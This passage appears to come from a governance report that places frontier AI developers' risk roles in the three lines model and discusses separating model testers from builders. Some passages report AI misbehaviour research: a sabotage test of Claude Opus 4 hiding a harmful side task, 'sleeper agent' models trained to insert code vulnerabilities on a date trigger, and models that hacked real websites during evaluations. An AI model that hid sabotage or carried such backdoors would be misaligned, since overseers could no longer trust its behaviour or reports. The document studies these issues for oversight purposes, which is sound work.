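Google DeepMind is harder to fit into the model. In the 2024 revision of his article on internal audit, Schuett described the company's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding its AI ethics principles. Such a council is second line if project leads can overrule it and first line if it approves their projects. Schuett did not say which is the case, and his description is two years old, so any placement is close to a guess.

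The third line is a little clearer at Google DeepMind because its parent company, Alphabet, seems to have an internal audit function. Schuett thought in 2022 that such functions at large technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society. An auditor who checks Alphabet's accounts and data centres may never have looked at how Google DeepMind tests a model for dangerous capabilities.

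Meta, another large listed company, is presumably in a similar position. Schuett suggested that ethics boards could share third-line work with internal audit if they are part of the company but independent of its managers. One of his two examples was Facebook's Oversight Board, which is an odd choice because Facebook set it up to rule on disputes over users' posts. The board would need a new mandate and very different staff before it could judge how well Meta handles the risks of its AI models.

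### The roles side by side

The lines in this table refer to decisions about developing or releasing a model. The assignments are less certain where a company has not described a role in detail or the description is old.

| Role | Reporting line | Decision power | Likely line | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leadership | Board | Approves or rejects safeguards | First | High |
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Recommends safeguards | Second | Medium: members may lead first-line teams |
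| OpenAI Preparedness team | Safety Advisory Group, for its findings | Tests and recommends | Second | Medium: the description dates from 2023 |
| OpenAI legal and compliance | Unclear | Reviews risk management, maintains one framework | Second | Medium |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Part of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Can delay a major release | Governing body | High |
| Anthropic chief executive | Board | Decides with the Responsible Scaling Officer | First | High |
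| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear | Approves development and release | First, with second-line duties | Medium |
| Anthropic specialists who draft Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, for the report | Assess risks | Second | Low: some may also build safeguards |
| Anthropic Alignment Stress-Testing Team | Unclear | Tests the company's methods | Second | Low |
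| Anthropic safety and risk committee | Part of the board | Unclear | Governing body | High |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Independent of management | Elects most directors, approves some Risk Reports | Governing body | Medium: the standard model has no such body |
| Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council | Unclear | Upholds ethics principles | Second | Low: the description dates from 2024 |
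| Alphabet internal audit | Board, if it follows the usual practice | None | Third | Low for AI risks |

### When the builders of a safeguard also judge it

Five safety researchers might train a filter to block questions about making pathogens, spend a month trying to break it, and fix the weaknesses they find. They might then write in the company's risk assessment that the filter is strong enough for release. Building and testing the filter are both first-line work, since first-line teams are expected to check their own work. The claim in the risk assessment is different because executives will rely on it, and the researchers making it would look worst if it turned out to be wrong.

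Researchers who both build and attack safeguards are common because people who know how to attack a filter often know how to build one. Anthropic wants its internal attackers to find more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a program that pays people who report flaws. That team would count as second line only if it did not build the safeguards it attacks and does not report to the manager who built them.

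A company short of experts could have teams review each other's work. For example, the team that built the biology filter could review the cybersecurity filter, and vice versa. This is better than self-review, but each team may be lenient because the other will review its work too. A third person, perhaps from the risk team, should at least choose the questions and keep a record of the review.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for failures rather than building safeguards, comes closer to a true second line. Schuett suggests that internal auditors with enough technical skill might run similar experiments, such as testing whether a model can deceive its testers. The second and third lines would then do much the same work and differ only in whom they report to.

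### When an adviser also approves

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, which is a first-line power. The same officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, monitors whether the policy gets enough resources, and receives reports of violations, which would be second-line duties at a bank. The officer also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear.

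Anthropic lets employees take a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one director receives it, and the board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. These are good defences against misconduct, but they do less about an honest mistake, such as reading the policy too leniently, because it may not occur to anyone to report it.

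Campos and colleagues would not allow this combination, because they bar their chief risk officer from making risk decisions. Anthropic's choice still has some merit, because Anthropic needs its officer's approval, whereas OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

It is hard to tell how much power the officer has in practice. Anthropic gives the decision to the chief executive and the officer jointly and does not specify what happens if they disagree. It describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", so the officer could also run research or depend on the chief executive for promotion. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Sharma advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target, which is also the right test of the officer's authority.

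The role would be easier to place if the chief executive made release decisions alone, the officer had a veto, and disagreements went to the board's safety and risk committee. The officer would then be a second-line reviewer who could block a release but did not share ownership of it. The arrangement would still fail if the chief executive could replace an officer who used the veto too often, so the committee would also need a say in hiring and dismissing the officer.

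### Should safety teams form the second line?

Schuett noted that many AI companies have technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams that could take on second-line duties. He wrote that companies should "arguably avoid" giving them these duties because the teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A company that wants to use them anyway should prepare them for the wider role, for example with workshops.

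That reason is rather weak, but there are better ones. Safety researchers build many of the safeguards that a second line has to judge. A policy team may have to persuade legislators that the company is careful, which is poor preparation for looking for carelessness. Research staff may also want to publish and explore, while a second line has to repeat the same dull checks every quarter and record the results, so they could easily give this new duty the lowest priority.

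Yet Schuett's list of what the second line needs to know weakens his argument. It includes how to make language models more truthful, how to set thresholds for fairness, and how to attack safety filters. A company would look for this knowledge in its technical safety and ethics teams. A risk manager from an airline may run an excellent process but be unable to judge whether a test of a new model was any good. Schuett also says laboratories without a risk team may assign risk duties to people in other teams, but if the safety, ethics, policy and governance teams are all unsuitable, few candidates remain besides lawyers and the researchers who build the models.

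His reason has also become weaker. Since 2023 developers have given safety staff formal tasks in their frameworks, and people with written duties can hardly think that risk management is someone else's job. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness team was to report on risks and recommend changes, and the heads of Preparedness and Safety Systems can now propose amendments to the company's Frontier Governance Framework.

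It is probably better to recruit some of the second line from safety teams than to turn whole teams into the second line. A few researchers could move to the risk team for a year or two. They would never review their own earlier work, and their manager would not run a product. The rest of the safety team would stay in the first line and keep building safeguards. The first line would lose some of its best people, whom a small company may not be able to spare. If such a company blends the first two lines instead, it should tell its board plainly that nobody in management outside the team that built the safeguards is reviewing them.

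Policy and ethics staff can support the second line by advising on what the public would accept or how a regulator might react, but they may not be able to challenge an evaluation of a model's hacking skill.

### Missing functions

In 2024 Schuett found no public sign that frontier AI developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or the three lines model. He could not tell whether they had a central risk function. He warned that companies might have kept some structures private or given them other names. Two years later, some of these gaps have closed more than others.

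The board committee is the clearest gain. Anthropic's safety and risk committee matches what Schuett was looking for, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee covers at least the risks of major releases. But Anthropic's committee consists of two people with other careers, and it is unclear whether they can keep up with a company that publishes a long Risk Report every few months.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's governance framework assigns any duty to a chief risk officer. OpenAI's chief compliance officer, chief information security officer, general counsel and heads of two safety departments can all propose changes to the framework, but no one is clearly accountable for the whole risk management process. Anthropic does have a single accountable person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, but only for catastrophic risk.

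The same limit applies to the central risk function. Anthropic deliberately confines its policy to the most severe harms and deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI's policy covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Both choices are defensible, because a policy about everything tends to be vague. But neither company gives a team the task of comparing these dangers with others, such as a privacy failure or dependence on one chip supplier, or of identifying risks that none of its policies cover.

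In 2024, Anthropic planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee security programs. In December 2025, OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025) describes as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. These councils do not fill the gap, because both focus on security and OpenAI's role is to give advice.

Internal audit remains the largest gap. Neither company gives internal audit a role in the documents that govern its most dangerous models. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy, but it does not name a reviewer independent of management or promise to send the results to the board. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Either company could have internal auditors for its accounts without mentioning them in a safety framework, and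 those auditors would be a start, as Alphabet's are.

Going public may change this less than one might expect. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. But Anthropic applied to list on Nasdaq, so the New York Stock Exchange's rule on internal audit does not apply to it. Even an exchange that requires internal audit does not necessarily require the auditors to examine AI models.

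## Hub-and-spoke programs at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google put AI into so many products that no single group could follow them all closely. Their programs for managing AI risk resemble a hub-and-spoke design, though Google's only loosely. The hub is a central office that writes the company's AI policy and handles hard cases. The spokes are designated staff in the product groups who help colleagues apply the policy and pass cases they can't settle to the hub.

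Staff in a product group know the product, and the central office knows what other groups have done with similar ones. The office doesn't have to read everything, but it depends on others to recognize hard cases and send them in.

### Microsoft's central office and its champions

Microsoft's hub is the Office of Responsible AI. Its rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, dates from 2019, and more than 80 employees from over 30 teams recently helped rebuild it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Some rules apply to every AI product, while others apply only in certain situations, such as when a product can act on its own or hold open-ended personal conversations.

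A Responsible AI Council supports the program and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, whose members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. Leaders in each division carry out policy changes on the members' behalf. Inside the product groups, "responsible AI champions" help engineers apply the Standard day to day. Microsoft describes this structure without saying how many people work in it.

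Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software then selects the requirements that match the product's risk level.

Harder cases go to the Sensitive Uses team. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The team has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, including over 450 in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. One was Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and arrange meetings for a user. Nearly 30% of the year's cases involved systems that Microsoft built for a particular customer.

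Microsoft requires teams to notify the Office of sensitive uses, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The Office also defines "restricted uses", which limit what teams may develop or deploy. These are real powers, but a team that misjudges its own product may never notify the Office. Microsoft has added quality checks to its process for categorizing products, but it does not say how often they find a product in the wrong category.

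### Copilot Health, from product team to release

Copilot Health is a section of Microsoft's chatbot where users can ask questions about their health and combine them with medical records and data from wearable devices. A champion would normally help the product team work out which rules apply, although Microsoft doesn't mention one in this case. The product went through a Sensitive Use review because health information is sensitive.

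The team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main dangers, that the chatbot might rely on poor sources and that it might answer before it had enough information. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about calf pain but does not mention a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain after such a flight can point to a blood clot, so a plausible answer about muscle strain could be dangerous. The team therefore designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, and applied a published method for judging the credibility of health sources. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate the product's safety and clarity. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States.

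Microsoft does not say which executives approved the release, and it is unclear whether the Office could have refused it. Outsiders can see that the precautions were sensible, but not whether anyone argued for stronger ones. Microsoft also does not report how many of its 450 reviews changed or stopped a product, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews were demanding or a formality.

### Executive approval of frontier models

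Microsoft specifies who decides about its most capable models in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same title. Staff test general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, at several points during training and again before release. A model that shows frontier capabilities then gets a deeper assessment of specific dangers, including help with weapons or cyberattacks. Each danger receives a score of low, medium, high or critical. If a score is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards until it falls to medium or low. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently.

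The results and a recommendation go to the Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program. They make the final decision and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, so the executives in charge of the program also check its work. They may delegate both tasks, and the framework doesn't limit who the delegates can be, so a delegate could come from the division that built the model.

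Microsoft also makes the framework subject to "independent internal audit and board oversight". This is more than Anthropic or OpenAI promise in their equivalent documents, and it gives Microsoft a third line for frontier AI, at least on paper. But the promise is a single clause about general corporate procedures, and it does not commit the auditors to examine any particular model or to repeat their audits at set intervals.

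The auditors would have little to check against for some risks. Microsoft has written thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, but it is still researching how to test a model for loss of control and harmful manipulation, and how much of those risks to accept. For these two risks, an auditor could confirm that the research was under way but not that a model had passed.

Information about AI may also reach Microsoft's board through separate committees. The program's leaders regularly brief the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, while internal auditors, as Schuett notes, usually report to an audit committee. If Microsoft's auditors follow that practice, directors will have to compare the two groups' accounts themselves.

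Schuett named Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) Committee, along with Facebook's Oversight Board, as an ethics board that could share third-line work. Aether was also an odd candidate, because a committee that advises management is closer to the second line. When Microsoft described the people and processes behind its program in 2026, it did not name Aether as having a role.

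### Google's launch reviews

Google has no obvious counterpart to the Office of Responsible AI. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications built on those models go through centralized expert risk reviews and various launch forums. Google doesn't describe anyone like Microsoft's champions, so the spokes of its program are harder to identify than the hub.

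The Launch Review forum makes Google DeepMind somewhat easier to place in the three lines model. The forum approves releases, so it belongs to the first line for those decisions, regardless of what the company's safety councils do.

The most senior body in Google's account is the AGI Futures Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The council includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, and it advises the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities. Serving on it should help directors understand a difficult subject, but may also make it harder for them to question managers who follow advice the directors helped write. The council's stated job does not include settling disputes over individual launches, and Google does not explain who would settle them.

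The forums also deal mostly with launches. Google presents research chiefly as a way to discover risks. In December 2025, for example, its researchers described how a network of limited agents might together perform tasks that none could do alone. Google says its responsible AI process covers the earliest research stages, but it is unclear which forum, if any, would review a risky experiment that nobody planned to release.

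The program has become more concrete since 2018, when Google published its AI Principles. Google has issued annual reports since 2019, according to its *Responsible AI*, and it expanded its governance structures for product launches during 2024. It revised the principles in 2025. Outsiders can now learn which forum approves a model, but not how often it rejects one. The clearest figure Google gives is for testing by one team of specialists, who try to make products generate harmful content and completed more than 350 exercises in 2025.

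### How the programs compare with the three lines

Neither company describes its program in terms of the three lines model, so any match with the model is an outsider's interpretation. Microsoft organizes its report around "govern, map, measure and manage", four functions from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Google describes a "multi-layered approach".

| Part of the program | Main role | Nearest line |
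|---|---|---|
| Product teams at both companies | Build products and manage their risks | First |
| Microsoft's champions | Advise colleagues in their product group | Second by task, first by position |
| Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Sets restrictions and reviews sensitive uses | Second, unless it approves releases |
| Google's central risk reviewers | Review application launches | Second, unless they approve launches |
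| Microsoft's Executive Officers | Approve frontier model releases | First |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | First |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Council | Oversees the program | Management, with roles in both lines |
| Google's AGI Futures Council | Advises the board and management | None |
| Microsoft's internal audit | Can examine the frontier framework | Third |

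The hub resembles the second line, and product teams fit the first line well. Champions are harder to classify because they give advice, which is second-line work, to people whose deadlines they probably share. Arndorfer and Minto's concern about reviewers who work too close to risk-takers applies even more to champions. The role is still useful because an engineer may ask a colleague a question she would never send to a central office. But a company shouldn't treat a champion's agreement as effective challenge, meaning review by someone with the competence, independence and authority to change a decision.

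The hub's position in the three lines model depends on its powers. Suppose a user with a blood clot gets bad advice from Copilot Health. If the Office of Responsible AI had only advised on the release, it could investigate with some independence, but if it had approved the release on Microsoft's behalf, it would be investigating its own decision. Microsoft could still let the Office approve releases, as long as someone else reviewed them afterwards.

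The lines also overlap at the top of Microsoft's program. Schuett puts a company's chief technology officer at the head of the first line, and at Microsoft that officer, Scott, helps lead the council. Engineers are more likely to follow a rule that Scott supports, but his role also gives the people who build AI a large say in the rules meant to restrain them. Smith may balance this influence, but the council's other members also come from within the business.

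Adding more champions or a larger central office would not produce a third line, because all of these people work for management.

### Extending internal audit or creating it

Schuett wrote in 2022 that, to get a third line for AI, large technology companies need to "bring AI to internal audit", while research laboratories need to "bring internal audit to AI".

A large company usually has auditors with an established way to report to the board, but they may know little about AI. An AI laboratory employs people who understand AI but has no audit function for them to join.

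A company could extend an existing audit function to AI badly without anyone noticing. An auditor who is new to AI will naturally start with familiar checks, such as whether each of Microsoft's 2,500 submissions has a completed form. Those checks are worth making, but they wouldn't show whether Copilot Health asks the right follow-up questions. The company would learn more by having a specialist review a sample of products that the software rated as low risk and look for any that should have gone to the Sensitive Uses team.

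Schuett also expected the three lines model to improve the board's information more at laboratories than at large companies, because most large companies already have internal auditors. That seems doubtful where the auditors do not examine AI, since directors of a large company would then hear about AI risk mainly from the people who manage it, much as directors of a laboratory do.

A large company should still be able to move faster than a laboratory, because its board can add AI to the next audit plan, while a laboratory first has to find someone to write one. But the company's auditors would also have to cover the accounts, the data centres and everything else, whereas a laboratory's auditors could focus mainly on AI from the start.

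## Separating those who test a model from those who build it

An internal auditor assessing how dangerous a model is must start from test results that other people produced. At a frontier AI developer, some of those people may have helped build the model. They have worked on it for months, their colleagues are waiting to release it, and a bad result means more work for everyone. Even if they are honest, this may lead them to test too little, give up too early on getting the model to do something dangerous, or read an unclear result as good news.

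Testers can also be biased in the other direction, since a researcher who has built a career on warning of some danger may be quick to find it. No company can hire testers who have no interests, but it can make sure that the people who gain most from a release aren't the only ones interpreting the results.

### How a conflict of interest can affect an evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone break into a hospital's computer network. The release is three weeks away, and the researcher running the test also helped train the model.

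The tester begins by choosing which threats to test for. She might test whether the model can break into a system by itself but not whether it could coach an unskilled human hacker, which takes longer to test. A test she doesn't run can't produce a bad score, so it helps if someone else has to approve her list. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the company's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. A long list can still mislead. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered eight ways in which its models might cause catastrophic harm on their own initiative. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that a company's success against dangers it has explicitly prepared for is little evidence of how it would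 handle an unexpected one.

The person testing the model also designs the test. If the model gets credit only for completing all ten steps of a task in a row, it may score zero, and the company won't learn how close it came. A builder probably knows in advance which kinds of task are hard for the model.

The next step is elicitation, or getting the model to show what it can do, for instance by giving it better instructions, better tools or extra training. If the tester puts less effort into this, the model looks safer and the tester finishes sooner. METR compared twelve developers' policies and found that only seven included an intention to elicit capabilities fully.

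Even a careful developer may be unsure whether it has tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without getting caught. When the model reasoned at length before acting, it kept mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic (2025) took this and similar results as evidence that the model could not reliably hide sabotage. But it also said, as readers could not have guessed from the scores, that it was not highly confident in its elicitation and that better instructions might noticeably improve the model's performance.

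The researcher also chooses how to score the results. Suppose the model breaks into the hospital network in 1 of 20 attempts. The researcher can report a 5% success rate, or the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will succeed at least once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, that chance over 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Both figures are correct, but someone who wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the 5% figure.

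Some measurements depend on the opinions of the developer's employees. Anthropic included an internal survey in its evidence on how well Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could work autonomously. Employees know the work the model might take over, but they also have a stake in the company's plans. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended that Anthropic change the framing of its surveys on internal model use, question more people and offer finer-grained answer choices.

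After scoring, somebody has to decide whether the result crosses the threshold in the safety framework. This often depends on wording, such as whether the model gives "meaningful" help, and the company can change the wording. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about the others. He expects that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless would modify the threshold or otherwise ignore the result. Sometimes the developer would be right, but the people waiting for the release should not be the ones to change the threshold after seeing the results.

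The last step is the report, where our researcher may give the 5% figure but omit that she stopped improving the instructions after two days. A company may also black out passages for security or commercial reasons, and these could contain the weakest part of its argument. Anthropic shows the full text to an internal review team and asks whether the redactions are appropriate. It did this for a pilot report in 2025 and for reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

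### Four degrees of separation

The developer could leave the hospital test with this researcher, or give it to another team under the same executive, a team with its own reporting line, or an outside evaluator.

| Who runs and reads the tests | What this prevents | Access | Speed | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that built the model | Very little | Complete | Fastest | Knows the model best |
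| A different team under the same executive | People grading their own work | Nearly complete | Some delay | The company needs more experts |
| A team with its own reporting line and withheld tests | Pressure from the executive who wants the release, and training to the test | Depends on the builders' cooperation | Slower, because builders can't see which questions the model failed | Testers may lose touch with how the model works |
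| An outside evaluator | Pressure from the company's managers on its own staff | Whatever the company grants | Slow to set up | Can be high, but with less knowledge of the company's systems |

Having a separate team test the model helps less than it seems to if both teams report to the executive who promised the release date. The tester has no pride invested in the model, but she still has to give bad news to that executive, who doesn't want to hear it.

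A separate reporting line protects the tester's job and pay, while withholding the tests stops the builders from training the model on the questions, even by accident. A company could easily do one without the other. Testers with secret questions might still soften their conclusions if they report to the builders, and a separate reporting line doesn't prevent testers from using questions that were already in the model's training data.

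An outside evaluator avoids the internal chain of command, but the company still decides what it may see.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind runs assurance evaluations in addition to the development evaluations that guide work on a model. According to the company's 2023 report on its first Gemini models, a group outside the model development team runs the assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. The developers never get the test data, and the group gives them only "high-level insights". The tests cover Google's content policies and dangerous capabilities, including biological hazards, persuasion and cybersecurity.

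Suppose the group asks a model 300 questions about pathogens and it answers 40 that it should have refused. The group could tell the developers that the model reveals too much in long technical conversations, without showing them any of the 40. The developers would then have to fix the general weakness. If they saw the questions, they could train the model to refuse exactly those, and its next score would improve even if it still answered similar ones. Each general hint also reveals a little about the questions, so the group would need new ones after enough rounds.

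The rule still allows testers outside the development team to report to the same executive as the developers. It is also unclear how closely Google DeepMind now follows its 2023 description, although it was still using the terms in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through both development and assurance evaluations before release. The report with more safety information was still "forthcoming", so outsiders had to trust the company about the results.

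Google advises other developers that public benchmarks are suitable for both development and assurance evaluations, which weakens the distinction because anyone can train a model on a public benchmark. By contrast, in an August 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind (2026) used cryptographic checks to let an outside evaluator test a Gemini model without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), while Google could not see the evaluator's questions. The same technique might one day enforce the separation between two teams in one company.

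Google uses the word "assurance" more narrowly than the IIA does. Its assurance evaluations measure a model, not how well the company manages its risks.

At OpenAI, by contrast, the Preparedness team tests models that other teams train, and the Safety Advisory Group has a say before and after the tests. This division alone does not show that Preparedness withholds its tests from the training teams or has an independent reporting line, so the safest reading is that outsiders cannot judge the team's independence.

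### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic's main separation is between the people who run the tests and the team that reviews their work. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the leader of the Stress-Testing team called it a "second line of defense". The first line, in his account, is the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards. They wrote a report on what a model could do and, where necessary, another on the safeguards. The Stress-Testing team looked for flaws in both before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to go ahead. This review is a textbook second-line task, and it shows the team's place in the three lines model more clearly than the team's name does.

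The team's research can also help it check a test without relying on the builders' word. It creates "model organisms", AI models deliberately given a dangerous flaw, much as biologists give mice a disease to study it. In its work on "sleeper agents", the team trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. Further training to make the models helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behaviour. If a developer argues that its methods would catch a dangerous model, the team can try them on a model it knows is dangerous.

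The best-documented internal review is of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might, on its own initiative, contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review, and METR wrote an external one. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the Stress-Testing team had the same information as the report's writers, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results.

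The internal reviewers disagreed with some of the framing but not with the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that both reviews raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. They do not endorse every concern, and they published without waiting for agreement on questions that more discussion might have resolved. The exercise led them to revise their threat models substantially, and it led Anthropic to change its training so that models' written reasoning would more faithfully reflect what the models were doing.

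Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the disagreement. But the report's conclusion was easy for critics to accept, because its writers could not agree on a precise probability, and two people can both call a risk "very low" while having quite different numbers in mind. The stakes were also lower than they might appear, because Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold that would have required such a report. Customers had been using the model for months, so a hostile review would have embarrassed the company but couldn't have stopped the original release.

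Anthropic also edited the report in response to its reviewers, which is sensible but makes it harder to see what the reviewers first objected to. METR (2026) avoided this problem when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published one review of the original section and another that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. An internal review team could do the same.

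Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the whole company rather than a single model. It includes models the company uses only internally and rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). So a company can reach a less convenient conclusion about itself, though the change does not show whether a reviewer pressed for it.

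The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Claude raised the same concern as Mowshowitz, that developers who know which measurements they will use may end up optimizing for them. This is a good point, but Claude is a product of the training under review, so its comments should not count as an independent opinion, though they may help human reviewers notice something.

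Reviewers who read only the builders' reports will miss whatever the builders have missed. In an evaluation that Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic didn't notice until the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. A second line therefore needs the logs as well as the reports, and time to read a random sample of the logs.

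### Sharing the tests but separating the judgment

Separation may make tests worse, because the people who built a model know best how to draw out its abilities. The pilot report contains good evidence for this objection. The researchers relied partly on Opus 4's written reasoning to judge whether it was hiding anything, but Anthropic's training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in that reasoning. A tester who did not know this might have wrongly treated the absence of suspicious reasoning as good evidence that the model was hiding nothing.

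Some knowledge is also scattered across the company. Bowman says that most of the work was gathering information by talking to hundreds of people about who would notice strange behaviour by a model and how quickly they would respond. The writers found that two or three of the dangers they were studying depended on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. An outsider with a list of test questions would probably never have found it.

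Developers should let builders help run the tests but have other people interpret the results and sign off on them. In the hospital example, a separate team would choose the threats and write down in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold. The researcher who trained the model would then help the testers draw out its full capabilities, and the team would record every method she tried. Someone else would score the attempts. The reviewers would write their conclusion before reading hers, and she could reply in writing. Whoever decides on the release would receive both texts.

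This deals well with generous readings but less well with weak elicitation, because a model can get the same low score whether the testers barely tried or it really lacks the ability. A second team could spend a few days trying to beat the builders' result. If the builders got the model into the network in 5% of attempts and the second team managed 30%, the company would know the first figure was too low. If the second team did no better, the company would have a little more reason to trust the builders. The reviewers also need the power to send a test back and withhold approval until someone has repeated it properly.

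The pilot took about six months, well over the interval between major releases that Gomez and colleagues report. Bowman expects later reports to go faster because they can build on the first. Even so, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it planned to publish the model's sabotage report shortly afterwards. The model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, includes a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", so Anthropic is evidently aware of the problem. A company short of time could do the full review only for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, and for the rest check whether the earlier arguments still hold.

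### Why separate testers are not a third line

A team that tests its own model is doing first-line work, however conscientious it is. A different team under the same executive can be a second line if it is free to report a bad result and somebody has to respond. If the executive can rewrite its conclusions, it is still part of the first line. A team with its own reporting line and tests withheld from the developers is a much stronger second line. Anthropic's Stress-Testing team also belongs in this stronger category if its leader does not answer to the people whose reports the team reviews.

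An outside evaluator doesn't belong to any of the company's three lines. It may be an external assurance provider if it judges how well the company manages risk, but not if it only supplies a score.

None of these arrangements creates a third line. Schuett distinguishes internal audit from the looser idea of any audit by a company's own staff, and a separate testing team fits only the looser idea. The team works for management, which uses the evidence it produces to decide on a release. Sending its findings to the board would not make it a third line, just as a chief risk officer who reports to the board remains second line.

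The testers also can't give an independent view of their own work. An internal auditor could ask how often the Stress-Testing team objected, whether anyone repeated a test as a result, and whether the objections became rarer as release dates approached. The team might answer honestly, but if it had never delayed anything, it would have an obvious reason not to raise the subject itself.

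## How second-line reviewers can challenge frontier researchers

A reviewer can have a separate reporting line and the right to send back a test, yet not know which test to ask for. Banks had this problem when they began to rely on mathematical models that few people outside the modelling team understood. Their regulators asked for "effective challenge", which meant that reviewers had to find a model's limitations and get the model changed.

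### The bank guidance and its replacement

Two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), described effective challenge in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. In the guidance, a "model" is a quantitative method, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has better incentives when he did not develop the lending formula under review and when his pay depends on the quality of his reviews. To know what to object to, he must be able to check the mathematics and understand lending. Influence comes from formal authority, rank and support from senior managers, and without it nobody will act on his objections.

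The regulators let developers do some of the checking, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically and did further work. They also treated past cases in which a review had changed a model as evidence that reviewers had influence. If reviewers found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until they were fixed.

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change, but it is looser in other respects. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still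 act against unsafe practices. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it fully, if it takes account of the model's limitations and considers extra controls.

The agencies also left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the exclusion and said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of "super intelligence", but Newsroom America reports that it sets no new expectations for banks.

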